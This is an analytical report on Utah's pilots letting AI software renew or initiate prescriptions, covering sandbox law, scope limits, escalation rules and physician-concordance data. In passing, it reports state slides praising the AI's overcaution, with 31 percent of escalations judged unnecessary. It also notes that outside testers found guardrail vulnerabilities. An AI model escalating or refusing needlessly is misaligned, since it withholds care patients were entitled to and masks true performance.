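# State and Local Pilots as Evidence for Allowing Autonomous AI Decisions

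## What state pilots of autonomous AI are and how they are authorized

In the United States, state law reserves many decisions for people who hold a license, such as those involved in prescribing a drug or driving a car. Some states now let AI systems make such decisions, within limits and under supervision, partly to learn whether to allow this more generally. An *autonomous decision* is one made by an AI system that takes effect before any person has approved that particular case. A *pilot* is a use of an AI system that a state allows for a limited time and on set conditions, to learn from it. Utah has run prescribing pilots since late 2025. Driverless cars in California and Arizona have a much longer record, under different legal arrangements.

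Suppose a Utah resident is running out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks Doctronic, a company with an AI health service, to renew the prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for the renewal. It is a contract that the parties signed in October 2025, although the heading still includes the word "draft". The patient opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside verification firm and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then searches Surescripts, a network for electronic prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a Utah-licensed clinician. A handover from the AI to a qualified person is called an *escalation*.

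If nothing conflicts, the AI asks roughly what a doctor would ask: why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, what has changed in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she should have. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates. It may not change the dose or start a new drug. Some conditions, such as a request for a controlled substance, are *hard stops*, which force the system to halt and cannot be overridden by the AI. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send the renewal back to one.

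In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, an AI handles prescription renewals, and physicians review fewer of them as the pilot progresses. Under the original contract, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, so the physician decides on the AI's recommendation. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every case afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Autonomous decisions therefore begin only in the second phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced Doctronic as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". But about three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to a status note in the Utah Office of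 Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

A physician's name is on the prescription in every phase, including those in which no physician has read the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that physicians may approve a refill "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". It also says that their licensing standards are unchanged. This slightly overstates the continuity, because in the Doctronic contract the state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI handled.

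### What a state can permit

Utah can make such a promise because states license physicians and pharmacists. They also license drivers and write the rules of the road, so the first decisions about driverless cars fell to them. According to HLTH (2026), the laws that Utah can suspend for a test cover licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

All of these are state rules, and a state can waive only its own. Doctronic must still follow every federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and Utah's office accepts that its pilots do not change the FDA's authority. Utah's approval therefore does not settle whether a prescribing AI is a device that needs federal authorization. To relax its own requirement, the FDA set up a separate pilot called TEMPO. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* reports that TEMPO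 lets up to 40 manufacturers offer digital health devices to providers in a federal payment program without the usual authorization before sale.

Federal and state governments divide authority over cars in a similar way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for how manufacturers build vehicles, and only federal authorities can grant exemptions from them. A state may let a car travel its roads with nobody at the wheel, but it cannot exempt the manufacturer from a federal standard on mirrors or brakes.

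### Three legal forms

Utah authorizes pilots through a *regulatory sandbox*, a program under which a regulator relaxes named rules for chosen firms while it supervises them. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026) lets the office sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, a contract that relaxes a named state rule for one company, one product and one set of tasks. The contract must specify safeguards, consumer disclosures, reporting and the *scope*, meaning the tasks, people, places and conditions to which the AI is limited. The office must audit the company while the contract runs.

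Both the office and the head of the agency that enforces the rule must sign the agreement. For Doctronic, the agency head was the director of the Division of Professional Licensing. The state's Medical Licensing Board, which has the most direct knowledge of prescribing, was not a party to the agreement.

To qualify, a company must show expertise, money, a plan for monitoring risks and "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". The words "potential" and "may" mean that a company needs only a plausible case to enter a pilot, and proof can come from the pilot itself. Doctronic's proposal is ten pages long, excluding its drug list, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now asks for 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside reviewers read, and for a working demonstration that officials can try to break.

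An agreement lasts at most 12 months. The office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time, so a pilot can run for three years. Doctronic's contract predates the 2026 amendment and allows only one extension, for a total of two years. The office may end any agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rule applies again. The state gives up some of its own enforcement, but companies can still be sued, and a patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal keeps every legal remedy she had before. The office also requires companies to carry insurance against harm from the AI or set aside their own funds to cover it.

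Two other forms are common for driverless cars. California uses a *staged permit*, which requires a company to apply to a regulator again each time it wants more freedom, such as permission to remove the safety driver. Arizona uses *self-certification*, in which the company declares that it meets the conditions in state law.

| | Regulatory mitigation agreement | Staged permit | Self-certification |
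|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Company negotiates a contract with the AI office and the enforcing agency | Company applies and submits the evidence that the rules demand for that stage | Company files a statement that it meets the legal conditions |
| More freedom for the AI | Company meets the contract's benchmarks and the office approves | Regulator grants a further permit | Company decides, within the law |
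| Duration | 12 months, with up to two extensions | As long as the permit stays valid | No built-in end |
| How the state stops it | Office ends the contract, with or without a reason | Regulator suspends or revokes the permit | State intervenes after a problem comes to light |

The form of authorization matters a good deal for learning from the results. A Utah contract can require the specific data needed to assess one product, and its expiry date forces a review of those data. But each contract has its own benchmarks, so two pilots may be hard to compare. Under a permit system, every company answers the same questions. Self-certification can produce experience fastest, but the state may have few records of it unless another rule requires companies to report.

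### The pilots so far

Utah made agreements for other uses of AI before it made any for prescriptions. Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions. Doctronic's prescription renewal program followed. Judging by the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*, it was already running in December 2025, a month before the state announced it. The agreement with Legion Health was in place by early April 2026, when TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) appeared. In October the state added three more agreements, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists by task.

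| Company | What the AI may do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions from a list of nearly 200 common drugs | Signed October 2025 |
| Legion Health | Renew existing prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs | By early April 2026 |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | Announced October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments for the skin | Announced October 2026 |
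| Expect Fitness | Screen symptoms and plan exercises for pelvic floor therapy | Announced October 2026 |

The Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots go a step beyond renewals. In a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and the AI only has to check whether something has changed. Nolla's AI makes the initial choice. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that it was the first in Utah permitted to do so, and that patients pay from $4.99 a month. Here, too, humans review the AI's decisions at first, but *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) said all three October pilots could eventually operate without that review.

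More pilots may follow. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the medical board, refers to about 40 new proposals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Arizona and Texas have also created AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026.

The usual defense of such experiments goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice. Brandeis wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", trying out new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The phrase "laboratories of democracy" comes from that passage, and Utah's statute echoes it in the program's name, "Learning Laboratory". The argument applies whether a state wants to add a licensing rule, as Oklahoma did, or relax one, as Utah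 does. It depends on somebody recording the results in a form that other states can use.

### Access now and evidence later

Utah's pilots are meant to give people care they would otherwise wait for or go without, and to show whether the law should change. In a fact sheet on Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and it promises data "before making permanent changes to state law". In its FAQ, the office calls evidence the main reason for these agreements.

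The two aims conflict most clearly over human review. While a physician checks every renewal, the state learns a great deal about the AI's judgment, but the physician's time limits how many patients the service can take. As review shrinks, access improves but the state gets less evidence about individual decisions. Utah has already faced this choice once. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 cases in total, but the office now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance. If the groups match the classes in the published drug list, of which there are at least nine, physicians must check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. The change delays the benefit for patients but produces much better evidence, since the state would learn little about blood thinners from 250 renewals made up mostly of blood-pressure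 and cholesterol drugs.

Timing is another difficulty. The office wrote in its status note that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, once it knew more about safety. This order makes sense for patients, but a 12-month term can end while the state still knows little about whether the service helps. By then some patients depend on the service and would lose it if the pilot ended, which makes an extension attractive regardless of the data.

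The office also judges the pilots it sponsors. The January announcement described an effort that "aims to demonstrate" that AI can improve adherence and reduce spending, whereas a neutral evaluator would have tested whether it does. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the aim was to let innovators proceed "without waiting years and years" while the state still protected public safety. Outside scrutiny has since increased. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that independent evaluators would join the program in October, and the office now sends new proposals to third parties for clinical and technical vetting.

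The medical board objected early. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended the program as a way to test AI in a controlled environment. In July the board wanted the pilot halted, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). Both positions are coherent, because a halt would remove whatever risk patients face but would also stop the collection of data that could show how large that risk was. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office.

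Even with good data, Utah would still have to decide what kind of permanent law to write. The office presented four models to the board in its slides. AI could work under a physician's supervision, or it could hold something like a physician's license after federal evaluation and a "digital residency". The state could also rely on structured clinical trials, or on monitoring each system throughout its life. A pilot that records only how often doctors agree with the AI would do little to help legislators choose among these models.

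Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026. By law the office had to answer any extension request before then, and the relief would lapse without an extension. The office's FAQ, which already covers the pilots announced that month, still describes continuation as "a decision this office has to make". Two documents should settle the matter. Doctronic must give the state a written account of use, harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the contract's end, and the office must report its findings to a legislative committee every year before November 30. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) covered hiring, a survey and a listening tour, so the 2026 report is the first that can draw on months of AI prescribing. In early December 2026, neither that report nor a decision on Doctronic was easy to find in public.

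## Stating the question and limiting what the AI may do

Before a state limits what an AI may do, it should write down which later decision the pilot should inform and what claim would justify that decision. In Utah, that decision is now fairly concrete. In November 2026 the state's AI office, working with a state representative, published draft language for a clinical AI law that legislators could take up in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a clinician has reviewed the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review". Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under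 a regulatory mitigation agreement. The renewal pilots should therefore help legislators decide which prescriptions, if any, software may renew without such an agreement.

The claim "AI renewals are safe" is too vague to help, because it doesn't specify which drugs, which patients or how safe. Doctronic's proposal is not much more precise. The company promises to expand access "without compromising safety or quality of care", and it names benchmarks without giving numbers for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the medical board, describes the officials' task as judging whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". That is a test for entering the sandbox, and a permanent law needs a different one.

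A testable claim names the task, the population, the *comparator* (what the state measures the AI against) and the margin, meaning how much worse than the comparator the AI may be and still pass. For example:

> When the software renews a blood-pressure drug at the same dose for Utah adults who have taken it for at least a year, serious drug-related problems within 90 days affect at most 5 more patients per 1,000 than when primary-care clinicians handle such requests.

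Each part rules out some evidence that might otherwise look relevant. Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. But a renewal requires deciding whether an existing drug still suits the patient, which is a different problem from an urgent-care visit, so the study doesn't test the claim above. The result can also depend on which clinician the software is compared with. It might do as well as a clinician who clears a queue of refill requests at the end of the day, but worse than one who sees the patient and reads the chart.

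The margin is the hardest part to agree on. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. Anderson asked whether 95 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, or 80 percent, or 70, and said that nobody knows. Statistical methods cannot determine the margin, because it depends on how much risk people will accept in return for easier access. Officials should set it before the data arrive, because afterwards anyone who wants the pilot to continue will be tempted to find its results acceptable.

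The margin also determines how large the pilot must be. If *p* is the rate of serious problems under ordinary care and *d* is the margin, a standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With the constants 1.96 and 0.84, software that exceeds the margin has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, and software that is exactly as safe as the clinicians has an 80 percent chance. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a serious problem under ordinary care. With a margin of 5 per 1,000, the pilot needs about 6,200 patients in each group. With a margin of 10 per 1,000, which would allow the AI to double the rate of harm, it needs about 1,550. The first two phases of Doctronic's original plan covered 1,250 patients in total, with no comparison group. Utah could still learn a lot from them, but it could not establish that the AI's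 rate of harm was within such a margin.

### The limits in Utah's contracts

The most important limit in Doctronic's contract is that the AI may only renew prescriptions. The health law professor Michelle Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. Renewing them is therefore easier than choosing a treatment, though not trivial. According to Tanner, Anderson warned that even renewals can be risky, because a patient's laboratory values might call for a change in the prescription. Doctronic's AI cannot change a dose, so it should escalate such cases, and the danger is that it never receives the abnormal result.

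The drug list in the signed contract has 192 entries. It includes vitamin E, melatonin and fluoride, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most of the drugs are low risk. The riskier ones still need a separate count.

The list excludes all controlled substances. This rule keeps out the drugs with the most potential for abuse, and with them the patients who have the strongest motive to deceive the software. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the status note of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office judged that the guardrails protect typical users and that hard stops block controlled substances, and it may well be right on both points. But few people lie to obtain lisinopril, so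 a clean record with such drugs is very weak evidence of how the software would handle someone determined to get an opioid.

The identity check has a similar purpose, since it stops one person from collecting several supplies through several accounts. If the software cannot match the name on the label or read the prescription, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support instead of escalating the case to a physician. The state should count these patients separately, because someone who cannot produce a legible label may also have trouble getting care elsewhere, and a pilot that leaves such patients out of its figures will overstate how much it improves access.

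Doctronic's escalation triggers are vague. The AI must hand over a case when complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts or when the patient may have a complication from the drug, but the contract does not give the thresholds. Legion Health's psychiatric pilot has more specific triggers, which TechRepublic lists as signs of suicidality or mania, changes related to pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms and mismatched records. Both companies may renew prescriptions for sertraline, a common antidepressant. Because the two Utah pilots have different escalation rules for the same drug, results from one may not hold for the other.

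Escalation also changes which cases the results cover. Software that sends half its requests to a doctor could have a perfect record on the other half only because those requests were easy. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah described Doctronic's system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". Overcaution is good for the patients in the pilot, but any claim about the software's safety should include its escalation rate.

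Finally, Doctronic may renew a drug only a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician. The contract leaves the number to "the accepted standard of care". Four 90-day renewals add up to almost a year without a visit, and evidence about a single renewal cannot show that a year of them is safe. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises a related concern, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and then check for other problems.

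Nolla Health's acne pilot allows more in one respect, because its AI starts treatment, and much less in most others.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew at the same dose | Renew at the same dose | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Drugs | 192 common drugs at signing | Antidepressants and similar maintenance drugs | Skin treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid |
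| Off limits | Controlled substances | Controlled substances, antipsychotics, lithium, drugs that need new laboratory work | Controlled substances, oral drugs including isotretinoin |
| Reasons to stop or escalate | Complexity, conflicting information, possible complications | Suicidality, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects, mismatched records | Age under 18, severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding, organ impairment |

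Most of Nolla's limits are easy to audit, because an inspector can check a patient's age or the name of a drug, but severity is harder to check. According to the FAQ of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software must stop or escalate if the patient scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, an overall rating of how bad the acne is. The common version of that scale runs in whole steps from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe), so the cut-off would admit moderate acne as well as mild. If the AI assigns the score, this limit depends on the same judgment that the pilot is supposed to test.

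### Choosing a limit: access to health records

Doctronic's software can see which drugs a patient has been getting, but the original contract did not require it to check the patient's medical chart. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make access to the chart a condition of renewal. A chart may contain kidney tests, blood-pressure trends, hospital discharge notes and new diagnoses that the patient does not mention. One of the office's examples is a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

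The office compared three options. Under Option A, the AI could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform. Under Option B, Doctronic had to recommend these steps, but a patient could decline them and still get the renewal, and the company would record the reason. Option C left the pilot as it was.

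The office chose Option B. Its main objection to Option A was that some patients would lose access, and it cited an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary-care provider and so may have no record to retrieve. This figure overstates the problem, because Option A would have let those patients in after a free appointment. It would have excluded only people who had no retrievable record and also refused the appointment, and nobody knows how many there are.

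The office also argued that A would add little safety, since the drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept, because the office's own memorandum lists kidney tests for patients on metformin and thyroid tests among the advantages of a full chart, and both metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine are on Doctronic's list. The office also proposes laboratory requirements for several other listed drugs. It adds that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase, but that protection is temporary, and a physician who sees only what the software has gathered will miss any test result the software missed.

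A better argument is that it would be odd to demand more of the AI than of the care patients actually receive. Clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without a prescriber's authorization, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. The office also acknowledged that this comparison is weak. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient, while Doctronic's pilot is in chronic care, where a long record is most informative.

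The last argument for Option B was that it would produce evidence about renewals in a real population and about the obstacles to sharing records. For that purpose, the design of the report matters as much as the rule. Option B creates one group of patients with a retrieved record, another who had an appointment and a third with neither. A single safety figure would combine these groups, whose proportions could change from month to month. With separate figures, Utah could begin to see whether records make a difference, although patients who decline to share them may also differ in other ways.

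The memorandum then turned to individual drugs about which members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns.

| Drug | What the office proposed |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it, along with others of its class |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, to prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and procedures before each refill, and escalate after any "yes"; limit the first fill to 30 days; require a physician visit at about day 90, a review twice a year and current laboratory values |
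| Prednisone and other corticosteroids | Bar autonomous renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules are far more precise than the original contract, and they replace its refill limit, which had no number, with dates that an auditor can check. They are also somewhat uneven, because the memorandum has no special rule for ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots, or for the diuretics furosemide and torsemide, though all three were on the list at signing. According to the office's FAQ, flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, have since come off the list. The State of Utah also reported "improved" requirements for health records and a clearer process for certain drugs.

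### What an exclusion costs

Every exclusion lowers the risk to patients in the pilot and narrows the conclusions its results can support. The narrowing is easy to underestimate because a good result for low-risk drugs feels like evidence that the software makes good decisions in general.

Suppose that software approves every renewal request. If 1 in 100 requests for a blood-pressure drug should be refused, and 1 in 100 of the wrong renewals causes serious harm, the software seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000. In a pilot with 1,250 patients, it has about an 88 percent chance of seriously harming nobody. If 5 in 100 requests for a blood thinner should be refused, and 1 in 10 of the wrong renewals causes serious harm, the same software seriously harms 1 patient in 200, or about six in a pilot of that size. These rates are invented, but they show that when serious harm is rare whatever the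 software decides, a pilot without serious harm is weak evidence that the software makes good decisions.

The riskier drugs also call for different skills. Renewing a blood thinner safely means noticing early signs of bleeding and knowing about planned surgery, which rarely matter when renewing a cholesterol pill. Nolla's exclusion of minors similarly limits what its results can show. Acne is most common in teenagers, so even an excellent result in adults would leave out the age group that most needs treatment.

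The easy cases can still show whether identity checks work, whether the software reads labels correctly and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and a failure in any of these would be a reason not to go further. Starting with them is also ethically right. Under the office's rule, it is less willing to test when the harm from a wrong answer would be worse and less reversible, and the evidence it requires "rises with the risk". But low-risk drugs cannot supply the evidence needed to add high-risk ones.

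The state could test the AI on excluded drugs without letting it decide. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a scale of autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. At level A2, the software prepares an order and a clinician must authorize each one. At A3, the software acts within set bounds without that authorization. They classify each combination of task and action separately, so one product could work at A3 for lisinopril and at A2 for apixaban. The state would then collect evidence about apixaban while a physician remained responsible for every apixaban renewal.

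### When the scope widens

Mello told Marketplace that "scope creep" is a risk. In her experience, people approve one use of AI and soon find they have let in "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare than we originally envisioned". She knows the program well, and the state's slides list her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

In its FAQ, the office responds to this kind of worry by saying that each agreement is tied to a single company, a single "described product" and a fixed list of tasks. The contracts confirm this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, grants relief "solely as outlined in the Proposal", and all parties must sign any change to that proposal. Doctronic's older contract is looser about changes and lets the office's director amend the proposal in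 writing after consulting the licensing division.

This addresses one form of scope creep well, in which a company quietly does more than it agreed to. It does not address the form Mello described, in which the state keeps approving more. Utah signed with Legion in March 2026, about three months into Doctronic's pilot. By June, Doctronic was in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October four companies had prescribing pilots, and one of them could start new treatments. Yet in November, Tanner found Doctronic still in the phase in which a clinician authorizes every request. Utah therefore allowed initial prescriptions before its oldest prescribing pilot could show how well autonomous renewals work.

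In the state's defense, it does not credit Nolla with Doctronic's record. Nolla has to start under full physician review, with narrower limits. If each pilot really has to build its own record from the start, a growing number of pilots is no cause for alarm. The risk is that officials, companies and the public will start treating earlier approvals as evidence, even though an approval shows only that a plan looked plausible.

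To prevent this, the state can treat each expansion of what the AI may do as a new claim. Before it adds a drug, an age group or a kind of decision, it should write down which part of the old claim changes, which existing evidence still applies and what evidence is missing. It could record this in Liu and Liu's "automation scope of practice", which sets out what a system may do and under which conditions. Liu and Liu also want systems to lose permissions when the supporting conditions fail. For instance, if Doctronic's connection to the prescription network went down, its AI could no longer run a check that every renewal depends on, so it should stop renewing prescriptions until the connection returned.

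### When the software changes

The product can also change while its description stays the same. In a section of its proposal on "continuous system optimization", Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its clinical guidelines regularly. The contract has no rule about versions. It requires software integrity checks, which can catch tampering, but it does not require the company to tell the state about its own updates or to repeat any tests after them. Physicians could review hundreds of renewals by one model, and a different model could handle renewals after their review ends.

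The company and the office should agree in advance on what follows from each kind of software change. Freezing the software for the whole pilot would also solve the problem, but the company would have to leave known faults in place, and after a year the state would have good evidence about a product that people no longer wanted to use. With every decision, the company should log the version of the model, its instructions, the drug list and the escalation thresholds, since a change to any of them can change the outcome. A correction to the wording of a help page needs only a line in the monthly report. For a new escalation threshold, the company should rerun a fixed set of past cases, including difficult ones that physicians took over. A new or retrained model should pass the same test and then return to full physician review for a set number of patients. The company should release an urgent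 safety fix at once, notify the office within a day and do the testing afterwards.

The company should also report results by version. If 1,000 patients pass through four versions of a model, the pilot may have evidence from only 250 patients for each. A company that updates its model often must therefore enroll more patients or show that the versions behave alike, which it could start to do by testing each version on the fixed set of cases.

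Performance can shift even when the company changes nothing, a problem known as *model drift*. Prescribing guidelines may change, different patients may sign up, or an outside supplier may alter a model the company rents. Rerunning the fixed cases every month would reveal many of a supplier's changes but not a change in the patients, so physicians also have to keep reviewing some new cases. The State of Utah includes checks for drift in one of the long-term regulatory models it presented to the medical board.

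Utah's draft law would partly address this. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool is running, which patients they use it on, and who may act on its output. The state would enforce this through the hospital's license, so the requirement may not apply to a company such as Doctronic, which deals with patients directly. A hospital could also record every new version without anyone having tested it.

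## Choosing outcomes: what agreement with human experts can show

Most of what Utah has published about Doctronic's performance concerns *concordance*, the share of cases in which a human expert agrees with the AI's decision. Concordance takes little extra work to measure because physicians already review every request in the first phase. Low concordance would be a good reason to stop a pilot, but high concordance is much harder to interpret.

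### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the state released results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information on the other 9 percent. They found 69 percent of the escalations justified and 31 percent overcautious.

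A second physician then looked at the renewals on which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97 percent must be a share of the renewals the AI recommended, since it recommended renewal in only 72 percent of all requests. If the first physician approved 91 percent and the second approved another 6, the second sided with the AI in two-thirds of the disputed cases, which is consistent with the office's statement that this happened "in most cases".

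The results convert to these shares of all requests:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician approved | 65.5% |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 4.3% |
| Renew | Neither approved | 2.2% |
| Escalate | Escalation justified | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Escalation overcautious | 8.7% |

The state's percentages start from what the AI recommended. For judging safety, it is more useful to start from the requests that physicians thought needed a closer look and count how many the AI would have renewed. These make up about 25.8 percent of all requests: 19.3 percent that the AI escalated and 6.5 percent that it recommended renewing. The AI therefore recommended renewing about a quarter of the requests that the first physician would not have approved as they stood. If a recommended renewal counts as a miss only when both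 physicians objected, the share falls to about a tenth. A physician who wants more information has not decided that the renewal is wrong, and many of these patients may have been fine. Still, both figures are less reassuring than the "97% agreement" the company publicly cites, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The 97 percent figure also depends on a second review that could raise agreement but not lower it, because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had objected. A rough correction is possible if both physicians apply similar standards and the second does not know that the first objected. The second physician approved 6 percent of recommended renewals after the first had objected. By symmetry, if the second had reviewed every case, they would have objected to another 6 percent that the first had approved. The two physicians would then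 both approve 85 percent, both object to 3 percent, and disagree on 12 percent.

On these assumptions, two physicians would agree with each other in 88 percent of cases, close to the 91 percent in which a physician agreed with the AI. This supports the claim in the State of Utah's slides for the medical board that reviewers agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". But two physicians would still disagree on about one in eight recommended renewals, so any one physician's opinion is an unreliable standard.

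Neither news report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Later data suggest a rough upper limit. Nonalgorithmic cites records that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published. They show 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below 72 percent, but the two figures cover different periods and probably count different things. Many requests may have ended before the AI could recommend anything, because the drug was not on the list, the identity check failed or the patient gave up. If so, the 72 percent describes only the requests that passed those steps, and the 91 percent is probably based on fewer than 600 cases. Even with 600 cases, the 3 percent that neither physician approved would be 18 renewals.

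### The company's earlier study

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, released in July 2025. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81 percent. Doctronic reported no clinical hallucinations (false medical content that the AI made up). Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI better in 36.1 percent of cases. Company scientists wrote the paper, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), nobody had reviewed it independently.

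The diagnoses differed in about 95 visits and the treatment plans in only about 4. This gap is plausible because many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment whatever the exact diagnosis. A patient with a cold and a patient with mild bronchitis, for example, may both be told to rest and drink fluids. But the gap also suggests that the 99.2 percent figure depends on how similar two plans had to be to count as a match.

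The study also did not test the main skill a renewal requires, which is noticing what has changed since a clinician chose the drug. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, says a renewal should catch problems such as overdue laboratory work, new side effects and interactions with newly added drugs. Software that treats sore throats very well could still miss a slow decline in kidney function in a patient who feels well.

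The study nevertheless helped make the case for the renewal pilot. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a department spokesperson for the statement that the AI's "prescription recommendations" matched those of doctors in more than 99 percent of cases, which most readers would take to be about renewals. Doctronic also quotes the 99.2 percent figure on its page about the refill program, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

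Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic could have collected such data by running its software on a clinic's past renewal requests, without acting on the results, and comparing its decisions with what happened to those patients. This would have been even safer than the first phase, which the state could fairly defend as a safe way to collect the data.

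### Why agreement is not safety

Physicians in the pilot judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered", according to Fierce Healthcare. Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and a hospital's records contain a worrying potassium result. If the AI never retrieves that result and the patient does not mention it, the physician will not see it either. The AI and the physician would then both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

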